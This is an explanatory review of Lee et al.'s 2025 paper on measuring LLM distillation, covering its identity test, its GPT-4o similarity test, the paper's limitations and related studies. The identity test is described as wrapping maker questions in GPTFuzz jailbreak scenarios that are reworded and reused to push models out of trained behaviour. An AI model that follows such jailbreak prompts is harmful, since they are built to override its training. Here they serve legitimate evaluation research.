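# Measuring how far a language model was distilled: the identity and response-similarity tests of Lee et al. (2025)

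## What the paper set out to measure

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed two tests that use only a language model's answers to estimate how far it is the product of distillation. They ran the tests on well-known models of 2024. Most of them, including DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, scored as highly distilled, while Anthropic's Claude, ByteDance's Doubao and Google's Gemini scored low.

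### What distillation means for language models

Distillation started as a way to shrink models. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described training a small student model to reproduce the behavior of a large, well-trained teacher, so that the student could run with far less computation. DistilBERT, a 2019 student of Google's language model BERT, was 40% smaller than its teacher and kept 97% of its performance. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) still uses this older meaning, in which a smaller student imitates a larger teacher to save computation and storage.

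In the older form of distillation, the student often learns from the full list of probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible outputs. A company that sells access to a chatbot usually provides the chatbot's text but not those probabilities, so distilling a language model now usually means fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on text that a stronger model wrote.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in symbols in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. A teacher T answers N prompts, x₁ to x_N, which gives yᵢ = T(xᵢ). Fine-tuning a base student S₀ on the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) produces the distilled student S. The fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the teacher's text becomes more probable, word by word. The student picks up the teacher's methods for solving problems, along with whatever else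 the text contains, such as frequent numbered lists or an occasional sentence naming the teacher's maker.

Some developers say openly that they have distilled a model. DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, and Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distilling GPT. The contested cases are those that developers don't disclose. Rawat and colleagues point out that a competitor can query a proprietary model at scale and cheaply acquire abilities that would otherwise require new architectures or datasets, perhaps in breach of the provider's policies.

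### Three histories that leave similar traces

Suppose a chatbot from a company other than OpenAI says, when asked, that OpenAI made it, and its essays read much like GPT-4o's. The obvious explanation is that its developers trained it on GPT-4o's answers, but at least two other explanations could account for much the same behavior.

One is accidental intake. People have posted chatbot answers all over the web, and developers collect them when they crawl it for text to use in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary documents. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, DeepSeek says it trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 only on plain web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly.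 DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this account, which covers pretraining but not the later fine-tuning. But the mechanism is plausible, and Lee and colleagues use it to explain one of their own results. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, often identified itself as GPT, and they attribute this to other models' output in public web data. They consider removing all such output too expensive to be practical.

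The other history is convergence, which requires no copied text. Developers who train on the same public documents, hire raters with similar tastes and tune against the same benchmarks may end up with models that write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Among the 25 models they report in detail, answers by different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers drawn at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, most answers across the 25 models compared time to a river, and a smaller group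 compared it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues say the cause of the similarity is unclear because companies keep their training secret, but that it could be shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic text. Their study therefore does not prove that models converge independently. It does suggest that strong similarity between two companies' models is common, which makes it weak evidence about whether one was trained on the other's output.

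The distinction matters because people who complain about distillation usually mean deliberate training on a teacher's answers. Accidental intake technically fits the definition, since the model learned from another model's outputs, but nobody chose the teacher. Convergence is not distillation. A model's false statement about who made it is hard to explain by convergence of style, although a model can also make up such a statement. Similar answers are compatible with deliberate training, accidental intake or convergence.

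Lee and colleagues do not make these distinctions. They remark that the field lacks clear definitions, but they give none precise enough to decide whether training on a web page full of ChatGPT answers counts as distillation. Their term "distillation degree" refers to what their scores estimate. It has no unit, and a model with a higher degree was not necessarily trained on a larger share of teacher text.

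### Why an outsider cannot simply look

Two parties could answer the question from records. The student's developer knows, or could find out, what went into the training data. The teacher's owner can search its logs for suspicious patterns of requests, and Rawat and colleagues describe defenses of this kind at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Everyone else has to work from the finished model. If the model is closed, as Qwen-Max and Claude are, outsiders don't have the weights and can only send prompts and read the responses.

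This opacity is the first obstacle Lee and colleagues list. They also point to a lack of benchmark data, which forced them to use indirect methods such as comparing outputs. A measure of distillation has to be checked against models whose teachers are known. Some existed in January 2025, such as Stanford's Alpaca, a 2023 model openly trained on an OpenAI model's output. But there was no agreed collection of such students, together with comparable models that had no such teacher, on which to test a score. Another obstacle, they write, is that distillation is so useful in academic work that many researchers avoid examining its problems.

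Researchers have since begun to test detection methods on models whose teachers are known. Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on the answers of three teachers, using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 of 24 students that improved. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Comparing embeddings of the answers identified the teacher every time when it was Llama 3.3 70B, in 17% of cases when it was Qwen3-8B, and never when it was GPT-OSS-120B. Results were nearly perfect when they compared the student with an earlier checkpoint of itself to see which candidate's text had become more predictable. That method requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, which makers of closed models often withhold. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* presents a detector that requires the student's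 weights.

By October 2026, many more test cases were available. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a study of detecting distilled models from the outside, distilled 50 students on each of 24 architectures, or 1,200 for each setting of one detection parameter. Lee and colleagues had no comparable set of models to calibrate against.

### The authors' reasons, and their two tests

Lee and colleagues credit distillation, a widely adopted technique, with saving human annotation and computing. But they worry about nearly everyone relying on it, because models that learn from the same few teachers grow alike. They expect such models to handle complex or novel tasks less well, and they cite three earlier works for the claim that distillation makes models less robust.

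Lee et al. also argue that distillation harms research. A latecomer can approach the best available performance by distilling the leader's answers, which the authors call a "late-mover advantage". University groups and less advanced companies then have little reason to explore new techniques. The authors call for more independent development and for technical reports that disclose more about training.

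These are reasons for measuring distillation, but the experiments do not test most of them. Lee and colleagues measure how similar models' answers are, not whether the models they rate as highly distilled are less robust or whether the laboratories that built them have stopped exploring.

In their Identity Consistency Evaluation (ICE), Lee et al. put questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" inside jailbreak prompts, which are written to push a model out of its trained behavior, often through role-play. A language model acting as a judge then counts the answers that contradict the facts about who made the tested model.

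The Response Similarity Evaluation (RSE) gives ordinary prompts to a test model and a reference model, which is GPT-4o in the main experiment. A judge model compares the two answers in style, logical structure and content, and rates their overall similarity from 1 to 5.

Lee and colleagues report in the abstract that well-known models, both closed and open, "usually exhibit high distillation degrees, except for Claude, Doubao, and Gemini." They also report that base models, which have only been through pretraining, show higher degrees of distillation than aligned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and behave as assistants.

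The claim about base models makes more sense if "distillation degree" refers to visible traces of distillation rather than to how much a model has learned from a teacher. Developers make an aligned model by continuing to train a base model, so the aligned version has learned from all the teacher text that the base version saw, and possibly from more. But further training can make the traces harder to find, and Lee and colleagues observe that instruction training greatly reduces a model's mistakes about its identity.

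### Versions, publication and authors

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) posted the first version, titled *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, on 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1. Its ten authors were affiliated with the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences), Peking University, two universities in Shenzhen, the Chinese model developer 01.AI, and Leibowitz AI. They printed a notice above the abstract prohibiting use of the work "as a tool for competition and attacks between companies or nations."

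A second version followed on 30 January and a third on 17 February. With the third, Lee and colleagues changed the title to the present one, and the list of authors grew to fourteen. The later abstract keeps both main findings, but it drops the word "excessive" from the first version's warning that excessive distillation makes models alike, so the warning now applies to distillation in general.

The third version also contained a good deal of new work:

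- a "hard score" for the identity test, which counts a hit only if the answer contains identity keywords and the prompt does not;
- an identity test of DeepSeek-R1;
- a fine-tuning check, in which the authors trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data to see whether its similarity score would rise;
- similarity scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer;
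- a limitations section, where the authors concede that some of their jailbreak prompts are strongly leading or ask for role-play, and may themselves cause the contradictions.

Lee and colleagues published the final version in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna, one of the main conferences on language technology. It adds another column of embedding-based similarity scores and a short discussion section, where the authors acknowledge that developers can hide traces of distillation by spending more on alignment training.

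The ACL text also has a table of release dates, which puts Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 in late July 2024, about two weeks before the reference model, the 6 August version of GPT-4o. Those two models therefore cannot resemble the reference because they were trained on its answers, though they could have been trained on answers from earlier GPT models. The table is not fully reliable, as it dates Claude 3.5 Sonnet to January 2024, when Anthropic released that model in June.

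The most consequential addition is a second limitation, "Lack of absolute evidence", which the abstract does not mention. As long as developers keep their training data private, the authors write, their methods "can only be regarded as relative evaluation methods." On that reading, the scores can at best rank models and cannot establish that any particular model learned from GPT-4o.

The paper's list of affiliations does not show that one author worked for the maker of one of the best-placed models, which is relevant to interpreting the ranking. The paper gives the affiliation of Zhoufutu Wen, a corresponding author, as Leibowitz AI. Wen's web page lists a research post at ByteDance Seed, the company's AI research group, from September 2023 to the present, and presents the paper as representative of a line of work that includes "competitor analysis". ByteDance makes Doubao, one of the three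 models the abstract exempts. This is not evidence that anyone distorted the results, and the authors released their code and data for others to check.

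## Testing whether a model misstates who made it

Developers normally train a chatbot to give its own name and maker when asked. If they also trained it on answers from another company's chatbot, some of those answers may have contained the other company's name. Lee and colleagues designed the Identity Consistency Evaluation (ICE) to get the chatbot to say such names.

### How the test produces a score

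To check the models' answers, Lee et al. wrote a short true statement about each model. They described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Claude, an assistant developed by Anthropic, a US company, and Qwen-Max as a model from Alibaba Cloud, part of a Chinese multinational.

Of the 50 questions, 25 are in English and the rest are translations. They cover the development team, cooperation with outside partners, the company's industry and other products, the technology behind the model, and geography, such as where the company is headquartered.

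Each question is part of a longer prompt, often a fictional scenario. These scenarios come from GPTFuzz, an open-source tool for finding prompts that bypass a model's safety training. In each round, the tool picks some scenarios from a pool, uses a language model to reword them, and sends them to the tested model with a question. GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, then compares the answer with the true statement. If the answer conflicts with it, the attempt counts as a hit, and the reworded scenario joins the pool for later rounds.

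The score is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts. With s attempts in each of m rounds, and hᵢ hits in round i, it is

score = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / (s × m)

A score of 0.25 therefore means 250 hits per 1,000 attempts. It does not measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. It also depends partly on the course of the search, because successful scenarios go back into the pool and later attempts build on them. Reusing them is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes a rate harder to estimate.

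### Loose, strict and hard scores

The loose score counts any contradiction of the answer key. In one example, Qwen-Max declined to play a character, then wrote that its development team was mainly in the United States. This answer conflicts with the facts about Alibaba, Qwen-Max's developer, but doesn't name another maker.

The strict score counts only false claims to be a GPT or Claude model, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic. It excludes the Qwen-Max answer about the United States and would also exclude a false claim to be Gemini, so it can detect traces of only two possible teachers.

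The hard score requires identity keywords in the answer and none in the prompt, because many of the scenarios are scripts with named characters. In one of DeepSeek-V3's answers, a character labeled ChatGPT says that OpenAI developed it, which is correct within the script. Lee and colleagues list this answer as a false positive, but even they have trouble sorting such cases. The first item on their list of genuine hits is another scripted answer by DeepSeek-V3, in which the ChatGPT character and a second character both say that DeepSeek, the model's real maker, developed them.

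The authors report all three scores for two DeepSeek models, shown here per 1,000 attempts:

| Model | Loose | Strict | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 340 | 250 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 440 | 290 | 50 |

Of V3's 340 loose hits, 90 contradict the facts without claiming a GPT or Claude identity. The drop from strict to hard hits is much larger. An answer that claims to be GPT or Claude almost always contains an identity keyword, so a strict hit that fails the hard test probably followed a prompt that already contained one. If so, about 180 of V3's 250 strict hits (72%) and 240 of R1's 290 (83%) followed such prompts. A model that picks up a name from the prompt may simply be continuing the story. R1 has more loose and strict hits than V3, but fewer hard hits.

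The prompts may not have caused all 180 of those V3 hits. Suppose that 720 of the 1,000 prompts contained an identity keyword and 280 did not. V3's hit rate would then be 25% in both groups (180 of 720 and 70 of 280), so the keywords would have made no difference. We cannot distinguish this case from one in which the keywords caused most of the hits if we only know the hits as a share of all attempts. Lee et al. acknowledge that their prompts may cause some of the contradictions, and they call for a method designed specifically for identity questions.

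The hard score does give a rough minimum. In about 70 of 1,000 attempts, V3 gave a wrong identity that the prompt had not supplied. In one such case, from R1, the prompt told a story about a language model called John and then asked about open-source contributors, without mentioning OpenAI. R1's written reasoning set the fictional John aside and then included a plan to say that OpenAI had created R1.

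Of the eight models in the main comparison, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the most hits on both the loose and the strict score. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 each had a strict score of 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro had almost no hits. Questions about team, industry and technology produced more hits than the others. Lee et al. suggest this may be because developers had left more distilled data on those subjects uncleaned.

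Lee et al. also compared the verdicts of the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with human ones, using 100 samples in each of eight groups drawn from DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Plus, Phi-4 and Qwen-Max. Depending on the model, 78–90% of the loose hits and 96–100% of the strict hits were correct. People agreed with 91–99% of the judge's findings of no hit. GPT-4o-mini can evidently recognize a false claim to be GPT or Claude. But this check doesn't establish why a model makes such a claim, and the inference to distillation depends on the reason.

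### Why the score is a poor guide to distillation

Some of the best evidence against that inference is in the paper's own table of strict scores for base models and their instruction-trained ("instruct") versions:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

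The claim that base models are more distilled rests on these figures. Lee and colleagues suggest that base models may lack the fine-tuning that would make them less vulnerable to this kind of prompt. That explanation is reasonable, but it concerns how easily the prompts work on a model, not how much the model learned from a teacher. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct inherits whatever its base model learned from other models' text, yet it has no hits under the strict score, compared with the base model's 211 per 1,000 attempts. A low score for Claude or Doubao could likewise reflect careful identity training.

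The base version of Llama 3.1 70B has a strict score of 0.288, above the 0.25 of Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Taken literally, this would make a Meta model that has only been pretrained more distilled than two of the models Lee et al. single out. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues text the way its training documents do, and in many of those documents a chatbot introduced itself as OpenAI's. The comparison is imperfect because the base model had not yet been trained to say it was Llama, but it does show that a model can reach a strict score of 0.25 without fine-tuning on a teacher's answers.

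Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT output, so Phi-4 is the closest this experiment comes to testing ICE on a student whose teacher is known. Its answers resemble GPT-4o's about as closely as GLM-4-Plus's do. If ICE detected distillation reliably, Phi-4 should have scored near the top. Instead it mostly named Microsoft, or described itself as a joint effort by Microsoft and OpenAI. Lee et al. did not count these answers as hits, although the mention of OpenAI could be a trace of the teacher. They infer, probably correctly, that Microsoft deliberately curated the data about Phi-4's identity. If so, a developer can distill heavily and still pass the test.

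The score can change sharply from one version of a model to the next. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), a successor to ICE, tested 16 models with 12 handwritten prompts, holding ten conversations per prompt. Models that could not take images got only nine of the prompts. If a model evaded the question, an automated interviewer followed up as many as three times. The models directly claimed a wrong identity in between 0% and 82% of their conversations. The rate fell from 74% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for the next version, Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6.

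Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible cause, but they describe their results as correlative. A company might also have stopped using a teacher model between versions. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen versions 3.5 through 3.7. If the accusation is true, Qwen's rate of wrong identities fell by 60 points while the distillation continued, so this second explanation seems less likely for Qwen.

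### Other ways to arrive at the wrong name

A model may also make the name up. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, favor this explanation, which they call hallucination. They tested 27 models with a set of 77 questions, stopping at the first error, and found that 7 models (25.93%) misidentified themselves in some way. Their counts are inconsistent, however. They count 2 proprietary models among those affected in the text but 3 in a table, which would bring the total to 8. Elsewhere they refer to 6 affected models.

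Their argument for hallucination has a larger gap, because it does not rule out distillation. They compared how often parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, appeared in the answers of a model that misidentified itself and of the model it claimed to be. When the patterns differed, they concluded that one was not a copy of the other, and that the false identity was therefore a hallucination. The comparison is useful evidence against the suspicion that a company has relabeled someone else's chatbot. But a student model trained on some of a teacher's answers can still use parts of speech at different rates from the teacher, particularly if most of its training text came from elsewhere. The study also assumes from the start that developers act in good faith.

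Lee and colleagues accept that hallucination plays some part. They noticed that models sometimes invented subjects such as "PersonGPT" during the identity test, so they asked every model who had developed PersonGPT. Llama, Gemini and GPT made up an answer. The others did not, including the models with the most identity hits, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. This is slight evidence against hallucination as the main cause, but it comes from only one question, and inventing a developer for a fictional product is a different error from a model misstating its own developer.

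*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Some of the wrong names look invented, such as "OpenCore AI", which Baidu's ERNIE gave as its developer. Most of the false claims named well-known laboratories. Five models named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. These included models from the American institute AllenAI and France's Mistral, so the problem is not confined to Chinese companies. ByteDance models are also on the list, although the company's Doubao did very well on ICE. The study suggests that text from the best-known laboratories dominates fine-tuning data. That would explain the pattern, but it doesn't show whether a developer collected the text deliberately.

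Models can also accept a false identity because someone suggests it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Four models trained to reason before answering did much better, giving the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, but it had 440 loose hits per 1,000 attempts, which suggests that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model that has learned the wrong facts about itself or is given a sufficiently misleading prompt.

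DeepSeek's own explanation is that its training data included web text containing OpenAI models' answers. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, the company adds that it did not intentionally include synthetic OpenAI data in the final "cooldown" phase of pretraining. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought that, given other laboratories' replications, R1's performance could be explained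 without such copying.

DeepSeek's two denials concern pretraining and reasoning examples, but ICE tests answers to questions such as "Which company developed you?", which belong with the ordinary conversational data used in fine-tuning. According to the supplement, R1 reused non-reasoning data from V3's fine-tuning, so R1's wrong identities are not a second, independent case. If that shared data contained answers by OpenAI models, both denials could still be true. The whole effect could also come from web pages, combined with less thorough identity training than Alibaba gave Qwen2.5. ICE cannot distinguish between these explanations.

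The language of the question may also matter. Li and colleagues collected reports that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. In 2026 some users reported that Claude sometimes called itself DeepSeek in Chinese. These are anecdotes, and the most likely explanation is that Chinese web pages contain many conversations in which a chatbot calls itself Wenxin or DeepSeek. It would be odd to infer from such an answer alone that Google had distilled Baidu's model, or that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek's. Yet ICE counts a wrong maker's name as a hit whatever the language of the question, and half of its questions are translations.

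### Claude's refusals in Qwen-Max's answers

The most persuasive evidence from ICE is the wording of some of Qwen-Max's answers. Lee and colleagues found that 32% of the model's strict hits concerned Claude, or about 80 of 250 hits per 1,000 attempts. In several, the model refused to take on the character in the prompt, then introduced itself as Claude, "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest", and offered to help within its ethical guidelines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the same sort of prompt in nearly identical words.

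Something in Qwen-Max's training apparently exposed it to Claude's refusals often enough for it to reproduce them. Role-play is a poor explanation for its answers, because it gave the name Claude while declining to play a part. The name doesn't look like a guess either, because it came with the right company, Anthropic, along with Anthropic's motto for its assistant and Claude's manner of refusing. A model guessing at its maker might instead name OpenAI, the most familiar candidate. The open Qwen2.5 models differed from Qwen-Max in that their suspicious answers referred only to GPT.

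The examples support the claim that Qwen-Max learned Claude's phrasing for a particular kind of request, but not the stronger claim by Lee et al. that it "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms". They also cannot show how Claude's text reached Alibaba. Alibaba's developers could have queried Claude themselves, fine-tuned Qwen-Max on a public collection of chatbot conversations that happened to include Claude's responses, or picked up enough such conversations from the web.

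## Scoring how closely answers resemble GPT-4o's

Removing other companies' names from the training data can keep ICE from detecting distillation, but a teacher model's way of explaining things is harder to remove. The second test by Lee and colleagues, the Response Similarity Evaluation (RSE), uses ordinary requests and doesn't depend on a model's output about its maker.

### How a pair of answers becomes a score

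The prompts come from three collections. ArenaHard contains difficult requests that people sent to chatbots on a public comparison site, Numina contains mathematics problems, and ShareGPT contains conversations with ChatGPT that users posted. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from Numina and 1,000 from ShareGPT.

For every prompt, they collected an answer from the test model and one from the reference model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A judge model compared the two. It rated their similarity in style, logical structure and content from 0 to 2 each, and their overall similarity from 1 to 5. The published score is the average overall rating for each collection, averaged again over the three collections. For DeepSeek-V3, with ArenaHard first, Numina second and ShareGPT third, this gives

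(3.926 + 4.130 + 4.251) / 3 = 4.102

Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest average and Qwen-Max the highest of any model from outside OpenAI:

| Test model | Average similarity to GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.240 |

The last row compares two versions of the same OpenAI model, so it is a useful reference point for the others. All the scores fall in a narrow range. Llama 3.1, the lowest, is 0.612 below the last row, which is about 15% of the distance between 1 and 5. This is partly why Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, at 0.066 and 0.138 below it, look very close to GPT-4o.

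Lee and colleagues plot the RSE scores against the ICE scores, but give no formula for combining the two and no threshold above which a score counts as high.

ShareGPT is an awkward source of prompts for this test because developers have used its posted conversations, which include ChatGPT's replies, as free training data since 2023. A model trained on these conversations might resemble GPT-4o on similar prompts even if its developer never sent GPT-4o a request. DeepSeek-V3 received the highest of its three scores on the ShareGPT prompts.

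### The ranking depends on the prompts and the measure

The scores for Numina alone put the models in a different order:

| Test model | Similarity on Numina |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.403 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.312 |
| Gemini | 4.310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.130 |
| Doubao | 4.125 |

Phi-4's answers resemble those of the August version of GPT-4o more closely than the May version's do. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT output, so this result supports the test. Gemini's score counts against it. The abstract lists Gemini as an exception to its finding of high distillation, yet on these problems Gemini scores 0.180 higher than DeepSeek-V3 and almost the same as the May GPT-4o.

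A likely reason is that mathematics leaves less room for choice. Two competent solvers will often set up the same equation and reach the same number by the same steps, so a judge that compares logic and content will rate their answers as similar. If so, a third of the RSE score depends partly on how well a model does mathematics.

DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao are on opposite sides of the paper's main finding, but they differ by only 0.005 on Numina, so nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's lead in the average comes from the other two collections. The lead also nearly disappears under a simpler measure, the overlap in two-word sequences between a model's answers and GPT-4o's, where DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.220 and Doubao 0.216. The judge apparently rated DeepSeek-V3 as more like GPT-4o for qualities that hardly affect word choice, perhaps how it organizes an answer. That similarity could still come from distillation,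 but the two-word overlap alone gives no reason to treat the two models differently.

The paper's appendix is of limited help with ArenaHard because its ArenaHard table repeats the ShareGPT figures, presumably by mistake.

### Checking the score on models with a known teacher

Lee and colleagues tried to validate RSE by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the evaluation data. The model's similarity to GPT-4o on ArenaHard rose from 3.554 after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to 4.222 after the third. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.926.

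The experiment shows that a model's RSE score rises when it learns to reproduce the reference answers. This is an easy test because the model was trained on the same material used to score it, whereas a real student model usually learns from a teacher's answers to other prompts. More importantly, the experiment doesn't show that a model with a high score must have learned from GPT-4o. Showing that would also require training the same model on good answers from another source, such as human experts, and finding that its score stayed low.

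The paper's results for reasoning models can serve as a harder test of RSE, although Lee and colleagues do not present them that way. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is one of the six models that DeepSeek openly trained on R1's output. If RSE can be used to identify a model's teacher, this model should score clearly higher against R1 than against a model that wasn't its teacher.

| Test model | Reference model | Similarity |
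|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (its teacher) | 3.783 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | OpenAI o1-preview | 3.757 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.679 |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.498 |

The real teacher's score is only 0.026 higher. The difference is hard to interpret because the two scores use different reference answers, and one reference model may be easier to resemble than the other. One of the tables these figures come from also appears to have its column labels swapped.

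R1 scored 4.679 against o1-preview, so the two models' answers must be very similar, and a student of R1 would naturally resemble both. This is a possible defense of RSE as a measure of resemblance, but it also means that RSE cannot pick out the teacher when several candidates write alike. DeepSeek-V3 presents the same problem, since a high score against GPT-4o could come from learning from another model that resembles GPT-4o.

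It is also hard to tell how high a score must be to suggest distillation. A model that DeepSeek openly describes as distilled scored 3.783 against its own teacher, well below the 4.102 that DeepSeek-V3 scored against GPT-4o. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the reference models differ, but treating only scores above 4 as a sign of distillation would miss the openly distilled model.

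R1's score is just as hard to interpret. R1 resembled o1-preview more closely than OpenAI's later version of o1 did. This could be evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1-preview's answers. But OpenAI may have changed how o1 writes between the preview and the December version, in which case the later o1's score is a poor guide to how high a related model should score.

### How similar would independent models be?

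If two companies trained good chatbots without using any of each other's output, the chatbots would still answer the same prompts on the same subjects, in the same language and at roughly the same length, and would often give the same correct answers. Their RSE score would be well above 1. Without knowing that score, we can't tell how much of DeepSeek-V3's 4.102 needs an explanation beyond these ordinary similarities.

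Llama 3.1 70B came out before the reference version of GPT-4o, so its score of 3.628 may roughly indicate how a model would score without being distilled from that version. However, text from earlier GPT models may have raised even that score.

The choice of baseline matters a lot when similarity is measured with embeddings. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs, but random pairs usually answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) proposed a more demanding comparison with two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

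They applied it to answers from 43 of the models in the original study. First they grouped the answers to each of 50 prompts by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups, which gave a median similarity of 0.723. Then, for 15 prompts, they had a language model label the main idea in each answer, and answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703. By these figures, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are about 0.1 more alike than one would expect from the shared prompt alone, whereas the comparison with random pairs gave a difference of about 0.7. The subtraction is rough because the models and prompts are not quite the same.

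In Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, similarities above 0.8 were still two to three times as common among the original study's same-prompt pairs as among pairs with different ideas, and they do not conclude that the similarity is an illusion. They also found that when the 43 models wrote a metaphor involving time, 90.2% of the answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models could have learned the comparison from human writing rather than from each other.

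Comparing the models' answers with people's would help show how much of the similarity is specific to language models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the paid participants' answers, so they did not use those answers as a baseline. Their baseline consists of answers from existing models, some of which may have learned from one another, so we can't use it to measure how similar independently trained models would be.

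GPT-4o may also be a poor reference. Jiang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to resemble models from other families more than most models did. If GPT-4o's style is close to the average chatbot's, many models will score high against it whether or not they were distilled from it. RSE scores for other pairs, such as Claude and Gemini or DeepSeek-V3 and Claude, would help show whether this is happening.

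### Looking for the teacher directly

Other researchers have tried to identify which model generated a given text, or which model was distilled to produce the one that generated it. This is a narrower question than how similar two models are. Because the researchers know the right answer in advance, they can report how often a method succeeds.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart answers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another language model had rephrased or translated the answers. So answers from different models can seem alike to a judge and still differ in ways a classifier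 can detect.

The classifier's mistakes offer some support for the RSE ranking. In separate two-way tests, it distinguished GPT-4o from Claude 99.3% of the time, from Gemini 98.7%, from Grok 97.7% and from DeepSeek-V3 97.2%. Its error rate was highest for DeepSeek-V3, at four times the rate for Claude, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found using RSE. However, Grok was nearly as hard to distinguish, and the test cannot show why either model is close to GPT-4o.

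To identify a student's teacher, a method has to detect patterns in the teacher's output that remain in the student's after training. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?*, using GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, as the student. They trained separate copies on the output of five open models (two Llamas, two Mistral models and one Gemma) to summarize texts, answer questions and follow general instructions.

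Similarity between the student's and the candidates' answers was almost useless for finding the teacher. A classifier that used only similarity had an average AUC of about 0.52. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one example, the student had learned to answer science questions from the smaller Llama, but its answers scored 0.71 for similarity to the larger Llama and 0.65 for similarity to its teacher. As with R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the score hardly separates the teacher from a model that writes like it.

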